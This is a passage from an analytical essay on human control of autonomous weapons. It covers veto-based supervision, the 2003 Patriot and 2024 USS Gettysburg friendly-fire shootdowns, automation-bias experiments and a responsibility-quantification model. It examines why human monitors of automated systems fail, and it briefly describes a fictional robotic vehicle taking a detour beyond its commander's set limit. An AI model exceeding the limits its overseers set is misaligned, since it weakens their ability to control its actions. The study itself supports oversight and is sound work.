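But the owner of a bank account can wait until morning to use it, whereas the supervisor has 20 seconds to act, so for her control requires noticing as well as acting. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also defines control as an ability, in this case the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The sleeping supervisor has the equipment to intervene, but she is neither sensing nor deciding. If sparing men who surrender is one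 of her goals, she cannot reliably achieve it, so by this standard she doesn't even have control.

It is also unclear what exercising control would mean here. If it means giving the order, a supervisor who studies 50 targets and correctly lets every attack go ahead exercises no more control than one who sleeps through them all. If it means deciding whether to give the order based on what the target is, only the careful supervisor exercises control. The second meaning seems better, but it involves responsiveness to reasons, which is part of guidance control and is not in Himmelreich's three clauses.

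### Control over the controller

Miller draws on both traditions. In his sense, a machine controls something if it makes that thing act, takes in data, selects among options in light of the data, uses feedback to correct what the thing does, and works to some degree independently of other controllers. By this standard, the drone's software controls its bombs. Human control also requires that the person understand her control and its moral significance, be able to do otherwise, and respond to reasons, including moral ones, in exercising it.

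Miller calls the supervisor's override a form of "human meta control", which means control over the controller. She can shut the weapon down or take it over herself. He assumes that the weapon works much less well when she operates it, at least in the fighting it was designed for, since otherwise there would be little reason to automate it. He also assumes that shutting it down leaves her side no worse off than if they had never switched on the automatic mode. That is plausible for a drone on patrol, but less clear for a ship that has relied on its automatic guns for the past minute and might otherwise have spent that minute preparing something else.

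Miller's three kinds of on-the-loop weapon all select targets within limits that people set beforehand, and attack after a delay in which someone may override them. They differ in what a person can do during the delay and in whom Miller holds responsible.

| Kind of weapon | Can someone override it? | Can someone judge each target? | Whom Miller holds responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is time to consider every attack | Yes, on every occasion | Yes, the people involved have enough time and information | The operator, perhaps jointly with the commander and others |
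| It faces a mass attack | Yes, before the response starts and at any time during it | No, and Miller does not require it | The operator, and perhaps the commander, for failing to override when they should; the commanders who deployed it |
| It faces a single attacker with civilians nearby | Physically, but not on the basis of a reliable judgement | No, although morality calls for it | The commanders who jointly decided to deploy and use it |

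His example of the second kind is a warship under attack from a squadron of crewed aircraft, with no civilians nearby. His example of the third is a suicide bomber about to destroy part of a city. He thinks deploying either kind involves a moral dilemma, which is more acute for the third because the weapon is likely to harm bystanders. Deploying the third kind could still be justified if letting the attacker through would be far worse.

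An override can be physically possible without being *practicable*, as with the third kind. Himmelreich's definition would still give the supervisor control there, since her order would settle the outcome. Miller looks to the commanders instead, which seems fairer to the supervisor.

The drone with 20 seconds and a clear picture is a weapon of the first kind if 20 seconds is enough to recognise a surrender. Treating a force of drones on land as the second kind would be riskier. Miller can do without a separate judgement on each aircraft because they arrive together and are all attacking. Soldiers on foot may surrender one at a time, so a supervisor who can only halt the whole engagement would have to choose between killing those who have surrendered and sparing those still shooting.

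Miller can blame the sleeping supervisor for not overriding the drone. But his conditions for the first kind, like Himmelreich's clauses, concern only opportunity. They require enough time and information for a reliable judgement, and a supervisor could have both without ever making a judgement. Miller's own account of machines suggests that control also requires feedback. The drone's software controls the bombs by taking in data and correcting what they do. Similarly, a supervisor who controls the software should follow what it selects and be ready to correct it. A supervisor who is reading a novel can override the software but receives no feedback. She could start controlling it at any moment, but it is doubtful that she already does.

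### When nobody is watching

Miller thinks weapons that nobody can override should be prohibited, and finds it hard to see why anyone would build a weapon without an override when they could include one. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends such weapons. He argues that a rule requiring human control over each attack would effectively ban them, and would also forbid anti-missile defences that few people object to.

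Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the firing loop, in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the policy loop, in which people set them. He thinks control belongs in the policy loop. People can limit a weapon through its hardware. For example, a drone with one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a five-mile range can't attack a city fifty miles away. They can also choose where and when it operates. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers. A careful officer keeps it away from building sites and farms, or sends it out at night when farmers are unlikely to be working. The officer can narrow its targets further by choosing which sensors must agree before it fires.

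Wood calls a weapon used like this a *will-extending* system. It may still hit something it shouldn't, but so may a grenade thrown into a building that enemy soldiers are firing from. Wood thinks the soldier who throws the grenade controls it even though he doesn't control who is standing behind the wall.

*Will-offloading* systems do the opposite. Wood's main examples are programs that recommend targets to a person who makes the final choice. If he defers to the program, he is no longer making a moral decision, even though every attack needs his approval. The same seems true of a supervisor who lets each attack go ahead because she assumes the drone has chosen correctly. Wood's view therefore reverses the usual ranking, since an absent officer who planned carefully may have more control than a supervisor who is present but defers.

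Wood also objects to the tracking condition for this reason. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office at whatever temperature feels like 72°F to him. One day he wears a thick sweater and the thermostat cools the room, although he is expecting a colleague whom the cold could make ill. The thermostat has not responded to his moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood says he still controls the thermostat and has merely forgotten his colleague.

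The example is persuasive about thermostats, but Wood's view is closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's than he suggests. They also accept that people can secure control of a machine by limiting where it operates. In one of their examples, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might stay under control if it had a lane without them. Keeping an anti-tank weapon away from farms follows the same principle. However, they doubt that today's weapons and commanders are good enough.

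The surrendering soldiers pose a harder problem for Wood than the bulldozers do. An officer can learn where the farms are and when farmers sleep, but soldiers may surrender wherever and whenever someone attacks them. Suppose a tank crew climb out with their hands up and leave the engine running. The tank is still large, loud and heavy, and it is in the expected place at the expected time, so every sensor reading still matches a target. A supervisor with a camera might save that crew, but limiting where and when the weapon operates could not reliably do so.

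Wood can answer that an artillery shell can't detect a surrender either, and we don't conclude that gunners lack control of their guns. That is true, but a shell lands soon after someone decides to fire it, while a drone may patrol for hours. Wood accepts that precautions must increase with the time and distance between launch and impact. He also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and assumes that users are competent and act in good faith. Even then, he argues only that such a weapon can be under control, and accepts that using it may be wrong for other reasons.

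### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the word "control" because they think it suggests a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. The new phrase comes from Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023), which recommends that commanders write "advance control directives" before a mission. Devitt took this idea from the directives that patients write about their future medical care.

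Hepworth and colleagues base their account of control on mission command, a doctrine with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of a mission, its limits and how much risk to accept, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In a fictional example, an unmanned vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers its commander three routes. He picks the one partly hidden by trees, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to notify him if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, and takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when he learns of it.

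The commander clearly had a large part in this journey, though he never steered. Likewise, the officer who instructed the drone and sent it out rightly gets credit under the proposal. The proposal accounts less well for the role of a supervisor who can only veto. She didn't choose the mission or set its limits, so any share she has in what the drone does must come from something other than commanding it.

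The comparison with human subordinates also has limits. Himmelreich uses it too, citing a US Army regulation that makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. But a soldier who kills surrendering men is guilty along with his commander, and a drone can't be guilty. Baum and colleagues add that a manager can ask a human subordinate whether she sees why an instruction matters, and correct her if she doesn't. Such a conversation might not change how a machine behaves. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the usual principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. They would place accountability with the whole team of people and machines, supported by testing, training and military rules. That might prevent accidents, but it could make it harder to determine who should have noticed a white flag.

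When nobody replied, the vehicle took a detour beyond its limit, which was reasonable because the soldier might have died if it had waited. For a drone that is unsure whether a column is surrendering, waiting is usually much safer than attacking. Its commander could order it to hold fire in doubtful cases until someone approves an attack. The drone would then not attack the men if its supervisor didn't reply, even if she were asleep.

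## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can either wait for an operator to approve an attack or attack unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. They destroyed a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in April, killing the pilot. Sharkey, who misdates the shootdowns to 2004, cites them as the kind of error that a short veto window causes. But the official inquiries found that people launched the missile that hit the Tornado and ordered the launch that killed the F/A-18's pilot.

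### From radar track to launch

Patriot's radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and its software works out what the object is. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) explains that the software relies on such things as the object's flight profile, where it came from, and whether it is obeying the rules for friendly air traffic. The system also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The two operators in the control station see the result on a screen as a symbol, which might stand for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's transmissions).

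In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, so the operator is "in the loop", whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which puts the operator "on the loop". An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He calls the automatic mode all-or-nothing because it gives operators few chances to influence what the software does. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the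 automatic mode.

That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles came in too fast for a person to manage each step. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, and in the following years it reduced the training and experience of the crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automating air defence. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that in the paper he had predicted everything that happened.

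### The Tornado

The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 11:48 p.m. GMT on 22 March, which was 2:48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait, so sources differ about the date. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet to Ali Al Salem air base. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

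The public summary of the British board of inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describes what the Patriot crew saw:

1. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system began tracking the Tornado.
2. A symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply.
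4. The track met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the crew launched.

They had about one minute to decide. The summary gives no finer timing than that.

Several faults had combined to mislead the Patriot crew. The Army had programmed Patriot to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so its criteria were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. Patriot could have checked a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) doubts that they could have checked the track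 that way in time. He adds that they could have narrowed the missile criteria by hand, but headquarters never told them to.

Sources disagree about how automatic the engagement was. The British board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, and FlightGlobal (2004) accordingly reported that the system was in "autonomous mode". The board meant that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that Patriot fired by itself. Bode and Watts write that US forces used Patriot in automatic mode in both wars against Iraq, and that its operators have only a few seconds for a veto. The board's account is better evidence for this engagement. It says that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide. The American investigation agreed that the crew fired and, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that they had followed the rules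 of engagement.

If that is right, the Tornado is a poor example of an unused veto. The crew had more power than a veto would have given them, because the missile would not have launched unless they acted. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, in which case the crew could have saved it by waiting. On Sharkey's own scale, this looks more like level 3, where a person must approve the target, than level 4, where a person has limited time to object.

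The Patriot crew could easily have held fire, but they had little reason to. The operator of the Uber car in Tempe could have seen Elaine Herzberg by looking up, whereas the crew were already looking at all the information available to them, and all of it indicated a missile. Holding fire would also have seemed very dangerous, since the missile appeared to be heading towards them.

It is harder to say whether the crew's own judgement was responsive to reasons. The board believed they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with a wider picture of the airspace, which suggests they were ready to respond to evidence that never reached them. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. A crew with that training will respond to what the software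 reports and is much less likely to ask whether it is wrong. A switch that fired whenever a track met the criteria would also have shot down the Tornado.

### The F/A-18

On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Meanwhile, some commanders had begun keeping their launchers in standby because they wanted a second look before each engagement. According to Hawley, this let them leave the system in automatic mode but prevented it from firing until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

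On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was killed near Karbala while flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the conclusions of US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft and decided that it was a missile heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each crew's report made the others more confident that they were tracking a missile. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

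Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference had created the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, which meant the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The Patriot missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, searched for a target with its own seeker, and found White's aircraft. White saw it coming and tried to dodge, according to The National Interest's *Fact*.

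The official finding deserves more weight than Hawley's account on whether anyone ordered a launch. But the two may describe the same order, since Hawley says that telling the batteries to ready their launchers amounted to telling them to fire. His account also helps explain how anyone could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary left unexplained, according to the Post.

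*Machine Failing* (2024), a history of military software accidents, offers a similar explanation. Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, known as "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second battery's report provided very little confirmation. Two radars that each make an independent mistake once in 100 tracks will both be wrong about the same track only once in 10,000, but if one cause misleads them both, that may rise to almost once in 100. The operators had good reason to trust three posts more than one only if the posts had reached their conclusions separately.

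What kind of veto these people had depends on whose account is right. If Central Command is right, the command centre decided to attack and could have decided not to, and nobody was waiting to stop an automatic attack. If Hawley is right, the standby arrangement was a strong safeguard until the director gave his order, because no missile would launch unless someone acted. After the order, the missile would launch unless someone stopped it, and there was no time to do that. The director didn't know his order would start a launch, so he could hardly have vetoed it.

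The director could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to do so, because there was enough evidence at the time to show the mistake. Hawley thought this was hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot in Vietnam, told the Post he did not hold the operators responsible.

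The board may be right that the evidence was on the screens, and that matters for assigning blame. But the option to abort was of little use as a safeguard, because the operators had just become more confident that the threat was real. If the ballistic missile had been real, aborting would have let it through to the troops below. The operators were paying attention and responding to reasons, but those reasons came largely from one another's reports.

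Someone who knows how a system fails can be a better check than another operator. In an account quoted in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with Patriot units, recalled that operators in a command post were staring at their screens when a technical representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

### Trusting the system

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to look into the shootdowns. He wanted to know how to make crews vigilant at the right time in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory traced the problem to earlier decisions about design and training. Hawley summarises its findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers had automated whatever they could and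 left the operators to watch for mistakes, which people do badly. The Army had then trained and encouraged the crews to trust the system without question, and they did.

Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. His point applies to the Tornado shootdown even if the Patriot crew launched by hand, because a person who always approves the software's recommendations only delays the launch. It also explains why he objected to the reprimand, since it is unreasonable to punish a crew for trusting the machine after telling them for years that it is right.

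The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's performance in the war more favourably. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same period, and the panel thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks rather than airspace with many friendly aircraft.

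Trusting the software was risky because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four friendly aircraft would have appeared as missiles, alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of the apparent missiles would then have been friendly aircraft. US Patriot units actually made 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. An operator who sees a hostile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong, and he can't learn that from the software's long record of correctly ignoring friendly aircraft.

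The panel also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot batteries shared too little information with other air-defence units. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. *Machine Failing* doubts that better operators alone would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time or information to overrule the software. This seems right for the Tornado, since the Patriot crew already had the final decision. Tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor told operators about it in training. Knowing about the fault would at least have given the crew a reason to wait.

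The changes after the shootdowns addressed some of these problems. The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and no Patriot fired again during the invasion. Hawley notes that this practically took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to fire. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, whereas in standby one ambiguous order could lead to an automatic launch. Trainers also began teaching crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

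### When weak control becomes normal

Bode and Watts, who study international relations, think the Patriot shootdowns belong to a larger pattern. They examined 28 air-defence systems and several disasters, and argue that decades of using such systems have lowered expectations of human control and made operators' limited role seem acceptable. In their view, militaries have already been settling in practice what human control means, while diplomats debate what it ought to mean. They call the acceptance of this limited role an emerging norm, meaning a shared sense of what is appropriate, even if no government has announced it.

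Since 1987, an American law has barred missile-defence systems from using lethal force without an "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, decision makers consider a similar requirement for "positive human control" met if there is a "warm body" at the console. A supervisor who never uses her veto, and perhaps pays no attention, would meet that standard.

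According to Bode and Watts, an operator with real control needs to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around her, and be able to scrutinise the system's decisions instead of over-trusting it. She also needs to be able to abort an attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the final decision, but they knew too little about the system's weaknesses and the surrounding airspace to question its output. In the F/A-18 case, several people were looking at the problem, but they apparently had no way of discovering that they were all making the same mistake.

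Bode and Watts argue more convincingly about what operators lack than about what people consider normal. They chose their case studies because something had gone wrong, and tighter rules followed the Patriot shootdowns, which one would not expect if everyone had accepted weak control. They reply that such changes were tactical and that nobody reconsidered whether to keep automating air defence. That is fair, but militaries may keep automating because missiles are fast, whatever they think of the operator's role.

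Some of Bode and Watts's evidence also suggests that the problem isn't confined to automatic modes. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner after mistaking it for a cruise missile. The operator had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because its software would not have confused an airliner with a cruise missile. If so, the operator made the error himself, and requiring a person to choose each target would not have prevented it.

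### USS Gettysburg

The US Navy made a similar mistake with far better equipment and more people involved. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, having mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other, as Task & Purpose reported from the Navy's investigation.

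People on the ship decided to fire. According to an article carried by Ubiratã Online, investigators concluded that the decision was wrong and also blamed poor planning and faults in the ship's combat systems. They said fatigue may have contributed too.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the mistake came about. The American strikes on Yemen that evening had drawn a quicker response than the Navy expected, and commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles. The *Gettysburg*'s captain was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern. For about three hours, the ship also lost Link 16, the data link US forces use to share information about what is in the air. As the aircraft came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the ship came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The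 two Super Hornets appeared on the ship's system as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The investigators found that people had wrongly assumed both the data link and the IFF equipment were working properly.

Other people could in principle have stopped the attack. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning that someone may be about to fire on friendly forces. But according to Seck's article, commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

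The crew of the *Gettysburg* made the final decision themselves. They formed a belief about two objects in the sky and acted on it, which is what critics of giving humans only a veto usually want. But their judgement depended on the same sorts of information that had failed the Patriot crews, and a decision to fire at a supposed missile is no more reliable than the evidence that it is a missile. If the ship's weapons had been in an automatic mode that night, a supervisor with the power to veto each attack would have had no reason to use it if they believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

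## Experiments on people who monitor automation

The Patriot crews acted on bad information, but a supervisor can also let a wrong attack through when good information is on her screen, either because she isn't looking or because she trusts the machine over what she sees. Psychologists have studied both failures. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth wanted to understand why wartime radar operators missed signals, so he had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

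### Missed gauges and wrong prompts

Mackworth's watchers had no machine to help them. In a study published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether such help makes people less watchful. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle and pressing buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

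The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. The students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while the students without it missed 0.18. At six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students obeyed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions. Almost a quarter of them obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Their reliance therefore wasn't blind faith, and telling a supervisor that her weapon makes mistakes may not be enough to keep her watching for them.

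The students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the others, although Aviation Today (2000) said the study should cause alarm about cockpit design. The aid prevented many small lapses but caused a few where it failed. Overall, that helps a pilot, who has to deal with all 100 events. It is less reassuring for someone supervising a weapon, because the weapon handles the ordinary cases itself and the supervisor is there for the ones it gets wrong.

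The six unannounced events put the students in a position fairly close to that of a supervisor with an unused veto. The students had to notice for themselves that something needed doing, and doing nothing counted as a miss. But they were also busy with a joystick, while a supervisor on a quiet watch is more likely to be bored.

In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings applied the idea of automation bias to military decision aids. She argued that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has given them an answer, and that time pressure makes this worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn found that experiments on automation bias still rarely dealt with military uses, and they ran a very large experiment of their own.

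### Friendly or hostile?

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a partly hidden aircraft whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the participants could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

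Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology and so trust it too much.

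However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than chance, so it was sensible for many of them to follow the advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of who trusts it too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring misplaced trust. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the advice against a picture guide. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent.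 When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, whereas the matched public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this, but they can't prove it, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people became much more familiar with AI in between.

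Both groups seemed much more likely to make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets did this in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, but these figures probably exaggerate the aversion. The researchers counted 516 rounds for the cadets, about the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions, or roughly 524). If they counted all of those rounds, the 44.4 percent includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

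Still, rejecting a machine's correct output can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed everyone on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, didn't accept the identification.

Participants in the aircraft task had to answer in every round, so they could not fail to respond. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether people act when no machine prompts them. For an unused veto, that is the most important part of the job. A cadet who answers correctly when asked may still say nothing during a long watch without prompts.

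### Why the results conflict

Other recent experiments on decisions to kill produced very different results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants a rapid series of eight pictures, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had been and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion. In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, even though the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. People who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies.

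In an Australian experiment, by contrast, wrong advice seemed to do no harm. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 trainee officers to operate a simulated gun protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each short film showed a stranger, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a phone or a camera. Some films had right or wrong labels that imitated an AI system's, and others had no labels. The labels made no detectable difference to whether the trainees fired. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees were confident enough in what they saw to ignore the labels. With only 81 people, though, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

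The two results are compatible. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that had been on the screen for about two-thirds of a second, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident to begin with. The Australian trainees could see the stranger for themselves. People probably rely on a machine when they have little other information, so a supervisor's own view of the target is very important. If her console shows only the symbol that the software has chosen, her situation is closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

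The largest of the military experiments found that participants distrusted the machine. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes how he, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross asked military personnel whether they would approve strikes. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), gives the sample as 2,015 Israelis, who used a replica of a real targeting system. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

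The study also measures how much people trust an AI compared with an intelligence officer, but a supervisor's employer needs to know how often people approve the AI's bad recommendations. People may trust the AI less than the officer and still approve most of the AI's bad recommendations. They may also be more careful when they know researchers will read their answers.

Automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part in the study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks like those in their own work. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The worst results may therefore not apply to trained crews.

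Trained crews work with machines that are nearly always right, which may itself be dangerous. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was consistently high than with one whose accuracy varied. People may also feel less responsible when they work with a machine. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets who played drone operators reported feeling less responsible for their decisions when an AI was involved.

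All the experiments here were much shorter than a six-week patrol. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for being either conceptual or reliant on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. The experiments make it reasonable to expect that some supervisors would use a veto and others would not, but a navy can't use them to determine which kind of supervisor it has at the console.

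### The Responsibility Quantification model

Another approach is to calculate how much a person contributes to a weapon's decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, do this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a variable X can take several values x, each with probability p(x), its entropy is

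H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because we have no idea how it will land. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

For a supervised weapon, let Y be the machine's classification of an object as "target" or "not a target", and let Z be the outcome, which is that the weapon attacks the object or doesn't. The human share of responsibility for the outcome is

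Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is our uncertainty about whether the weapon will attack an object when we know nothing about that object. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know how the machine has classified the object. In the model, this remaining uncertainty can come only from the person. The score is 0 if the machine's classification determines whether the weapon attacks, and 1 if knowing the classification does not reduce our uncertainty.

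Suppose the machine classifies 50 of 100 objects as targets, and the operator allows every attack on those 50 and attacks nothing else. Before we know an object's classification, the chance that it is attacked is even, so H(Z) = 1. Once we know the classification, we can predict the outcome with certainty, so H(Z | Y) = 0 and the operator's score is 0/1 = 0.

| What the operator does | Uncertainty before we know the classification | Uncertainty after | Score |
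|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes along with the machine | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Vetoes one "target" in ten and attacks nothing else | 0.99 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.24 |
| Ignores the machine and attacks half the objects in each group | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

The score measures how far the outcome varies independently of the machine, not how well the operator judges. The operator in the second row gets 0.24 whether her vetoes save five airliners or she picks the five objects by rolling dice. The operator in the first row could have got zero by studying all 100 objects and agreeing with the machine about each of them, or by paying no attention.

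A supervisor who is ready to intervene therefore gets a very low score. If one in 100 of the machine's "targets" is wrong and she vetoes 80 percent of those, her score is only about 0.03, because knowing the machine's classification is almost always enough to predict the outcome.

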